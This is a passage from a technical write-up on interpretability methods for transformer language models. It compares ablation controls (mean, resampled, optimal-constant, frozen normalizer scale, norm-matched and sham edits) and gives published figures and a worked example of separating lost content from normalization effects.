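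Resampling values from another text avoids the shortening, but that text's content can cause errors in later layers. In the same tests, the circuit kept less of the model's performance with resampled values than with mean values. So failure under resampling doesn't by itself show that the original content was needed.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson define the constant that optimal ablation writes as follows:

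a* = the constant a that minimizes E[loss(Mₐ(x), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, and Mₐ(x) is its prediction when the component always outputs a. Gradient descent improves the constant a, starting from the mean.

A constant carries no information about the input, so the damage that remains under the best constant is an upper limit on the damage from lost content. The expected damage from resampling is at least as large, because it is an average over fixed replacements, and an average is never below its smallest term.

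For the median component in GPT-2 small, resampling did 5.6 times as much damage as replacing the output with the best constant (optimal ablation). Its damage fell between that of mean ablation and zero ablation. Li and Janson also compared each method with a more careful replacement, which takes the component's output from the same sentence with different names. The ranking of components by importance correlated with the ranking from this replacement at 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

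Optimal ablation also gave lower loss on circuits. With 1,000 connections kept and everything else ablated, the best circuit's loss was 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampling. The ablation method also affected how circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand compared with those found by automatic search. Under the other methods, the search found circuits that were no larger than the handmade ones and had 70% to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the improvement was only 29% on the two-names task and 42% on a task about comparing years.

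A learned constant can still give misleading results. It is fitted to one dataset, so on a narrow task it may supply something that every prompt needs, such as a push towards names. Gradient descent may also miss the best constant, which leaves the upper limit too high. Even if the constant restores performance, that doesn't show which kind of mechanical failure zeroing caused, because a good constant can restore both the missing direction and the missing length. Recording the normalizers' scales during the run would show whether the length was restored.

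### Freezing the scale

A frozen scale tests the divisor directly. The researcher first runs the intact model on a text and records S at every normalizer and every token position. On a second run with the same text, the researcher zeroes the component, and each normalizer divides by the recorded S instead of computing a new one. The next sublayer after the edit then receives

γ ⊙ (h − w) / S_intact

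for RMSNorm, so everything that remains comes through at exactly its old size and only w is missing. In LayerNorm the researcher can freeze the mean as well.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* applied this to backup heads in GPT-2 small. On the two-names task, three attention heads produce much of the increase in the correct name's logit. Zeroing all three lowers that name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads partly compensate. Earlier research had identified eight of these backups. To find them automatically, the method ablates each of the other 141 heads, both in the intact model and with the main three removed, and ranks them by how much their effect on the output grows.

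The success measure is AUC, the probability that the ranking puts a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 0.5. Since removing the main heads also changes the scale, the growth might have been a side effect of rescaling, so the researchers repeated the test with the scale frozen:

| | AUC | Average growth, backups | Average growth, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scale | 0.941 | 0.076 | −0.001 |
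| Frozen scale | 0.983 | 0.062 | −0.030 |

The backups' two figures give the earlier 81%, so rescaling did not create the signal. It added about 0.03 to the other heads' average and only half as much to the backups', which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Freezing the mean as well gave an AUC of 0.978. Before these tests, the researchers replayed the recorded values on an unedited run and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001, a quick check that the procedure itself does not change the model's output.

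Freezing the normalizer's scale also puts the model in a state that no input produces. If an ablation reduces the residual stream vector's norm from 5 to 3, a frozen normalizer returns a vector at 60% of full size, and attention scores computed from such vectors shrink to 36% if there are no biases. If the model still fails, the cause may be these smaller vectors rather than lost content.

Freezing one normalizer at a time limits this problem and shows where rescaling matters. If freezing only the final normalizer restores the logits, the enlargement there caused the failure. If restoring them requires freezing the normalizer right after the edit, the failure began at that earlier point. The recorded scales apply only to the text they were recorded on, so the method doesn't work for free generation, where the edited model may soon choose a different token.

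### Replacements with the right norm

A norm-matched replacement has the length of a typical write but carries no information about the input. It can be the mean write scaled up to that length, or a random vector of the same length. Only the scaled mean keeps the mean's direction, so comparing the two shows whether that direction matters.

The closest published test is in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which also tried Gaussian replacement. This draws each coordinate of a head's output from a Gaussian with that coordinate's mean and standard deviation on real prompts, so the expected squared length equals the real average. The backups' AUC was 0.963, compared with 0.941 for zeros, 0.974 for means and 0.961 for resampling, so the result hardly depended on the replacement. The AUC of a simpler ranking, by each head's effect in the intact model, varied more, from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means.

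However, this doesn't match the norm perfectly. The researchers replaced the vector before it passed through the head's output matrix, which can stretch some directions more than others, and they drew the coordinates independently. The vector the head writes to the stream may therefore still have an unusual length.

Replacing a write with a random vector of the same length can change the scale of the stream. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 3 and the original write has length 4 in the same direction, for a total length of 7. In thousands of dimensions, a random replacement of length 4 will be almost perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so the total length will be about 5. Restoring it to 7 takes a perpendicular vector of length √(49 − 9), or about 6.3. Researchers who want to hold the scale of the normalizer's input constant should therefore match the stream's RMS (or its standard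 deviation, for LayerNorm) rather than the length of the write.

Another control is to rescale the shortened stream to its original norm. The next normalizer cancels this scaling, so it still enlarges the remaining components, but later writes return to their normal size relative to the stream. If this restores the model's performance, the damage came mainly from later writes changing the direction of the shortened stream too much.

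Noise can also make a vector too long. Li and Janson discuss a common method for locating stored facts that adds Gaussian noise to a name's embeddings. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. If embeddings have a mean near zero, the noisy vector is about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as usual. The normalizer then scales the original embedding down to about a third of its usual size, which weakens the name's content without removing it.

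### Sham edits of equal size

A sham edit disturbs the model about as much as the real one but leaves the suspected content intact. If both edits do the same harm, the harm isn't specific to that content.

As a control, *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the main heads in damage to the task, size of the change to the output and average depth. Removing the 16 best matches on new prompts gave average AUCs of about 0.40 for the backups, compared with 0.94 for removing the main heads. The backups therefore respond to the loss of those particular heads rather than to damage in general. The sets were not matched on their effects on the normalizers, so the frozen-scale run was still necessary.

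*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* compares each circuit with a random set of the same number and type of components from outside it. This controls for how much of the network is missing, but not for the length of the vectors those components write, which can differ greatly from one MLP to another. Matching types is also hard when a circuit consists mostly of MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, MLPs make up more than 90% of the circuits that one of the search methods finds, and the model has only 26 MLPs, which leaves few for the comparison set.

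Zeroing random coordinates can also be a misleading baseline. In tests by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, zeroing a random 0.5%, 1% and 5% of coordinates lowered accuracy by 0.97, 1.68 and 12.72 points. At 5%, zeroing the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by 15.17 points, only slightly more than zeroing random ones.

Massive activations could explain part of that jump. If a model has two massive dimensions that persist through 25 layers, they occupy 50 layer-and-coordinate pairs, and zeroing any of these pairs at every position would remove a massive activation. A random 1% of all coordinates includes at least one of the 50 with a probability of 39%, and a random 5% with a probability of 92%. Repeating the test with these dimensions excluded would show whether they contribute to the jump.

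A sham edit should also change the normalization scale in the same direction as the ablation. Adding a random vector with the same norm as the deleted write matches the size of the edit, but it lengthens the residual stream, so normalization shrinks everything else, whereas zeroing the write usually shortens the stream and enlarges the rest.

### One case through all the controls

Suppose zeroing an early MLP in an RMSNorm model raises the loss from 3 to 9. At a typical position, the MLP's output has a constant part with RMS 1.2 and a part with RMS 0.3 that varies with the text. The rest of the stream has RMS 0.4. If all three are perpendicular, the stream's RMS is √(1.44 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 1.3.

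For the sham edit, the researcher subtracts only the constant part. The edit has an RMS of 1.2, nearly the same as the 1.24 of the full write, but it deletes nothing that depends on the text. The table gives the divisor at the next normalizer, the size of the rest of the stream after division, and the approximate loss that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause:

| Edit | Divisor | Rest after division | Loss if content was lost | Loss if enlargement did it | Loss if the constant was needed |
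|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.31 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero | 0.40 | 1.00 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean | 1.26 | 0.32 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Resample | 1.30 | 0.31 | 9 or more | 3 | 3 |
| Optimal constant | varies | varies | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero with frozen scale | 1.30 | 0.31 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Random vector, norm-matched | 1.30 | 0.31 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Sham: constant part removed | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

If the mean rescues the model and the sham edit breaks it, the failure is mechanical, as it was when Sun, Chen and colleagues set massive activations to their means. The frozen scale and the random vector help separate the two mechanical explanations. If both rescue the model, the enlarged leftovers caused the failure. If neither does, the later layers probably needed the constant direction, although faded inputs or the random vector itself could also be the cause. If the failure comes from lost content,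 only the sham edit leaves the model working.

Real results will usually be mixed. Suppose the loss is 3.5 with the mean, 5 with the frozen scale, 6 with the random vector and 8 with the sham edit. Lost content accounts for at most 0.5 of the 6 points of damage, because the mean, which carries no information about the text, removed the other 5.5. Freezing the scale removed 4 points, so enlargement was probably the main cause. The 1.5-point difference between the frozen scale and the mean could come from the missing constant or from inputs at 31% of their usual size. Replacing the zeros with the mean while the scale is frozen restores both, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. A norm-matched random vector with the scale frozen restores only the size. If it lowers the loss from 5 to about 3.5, the short inputs were the cause.
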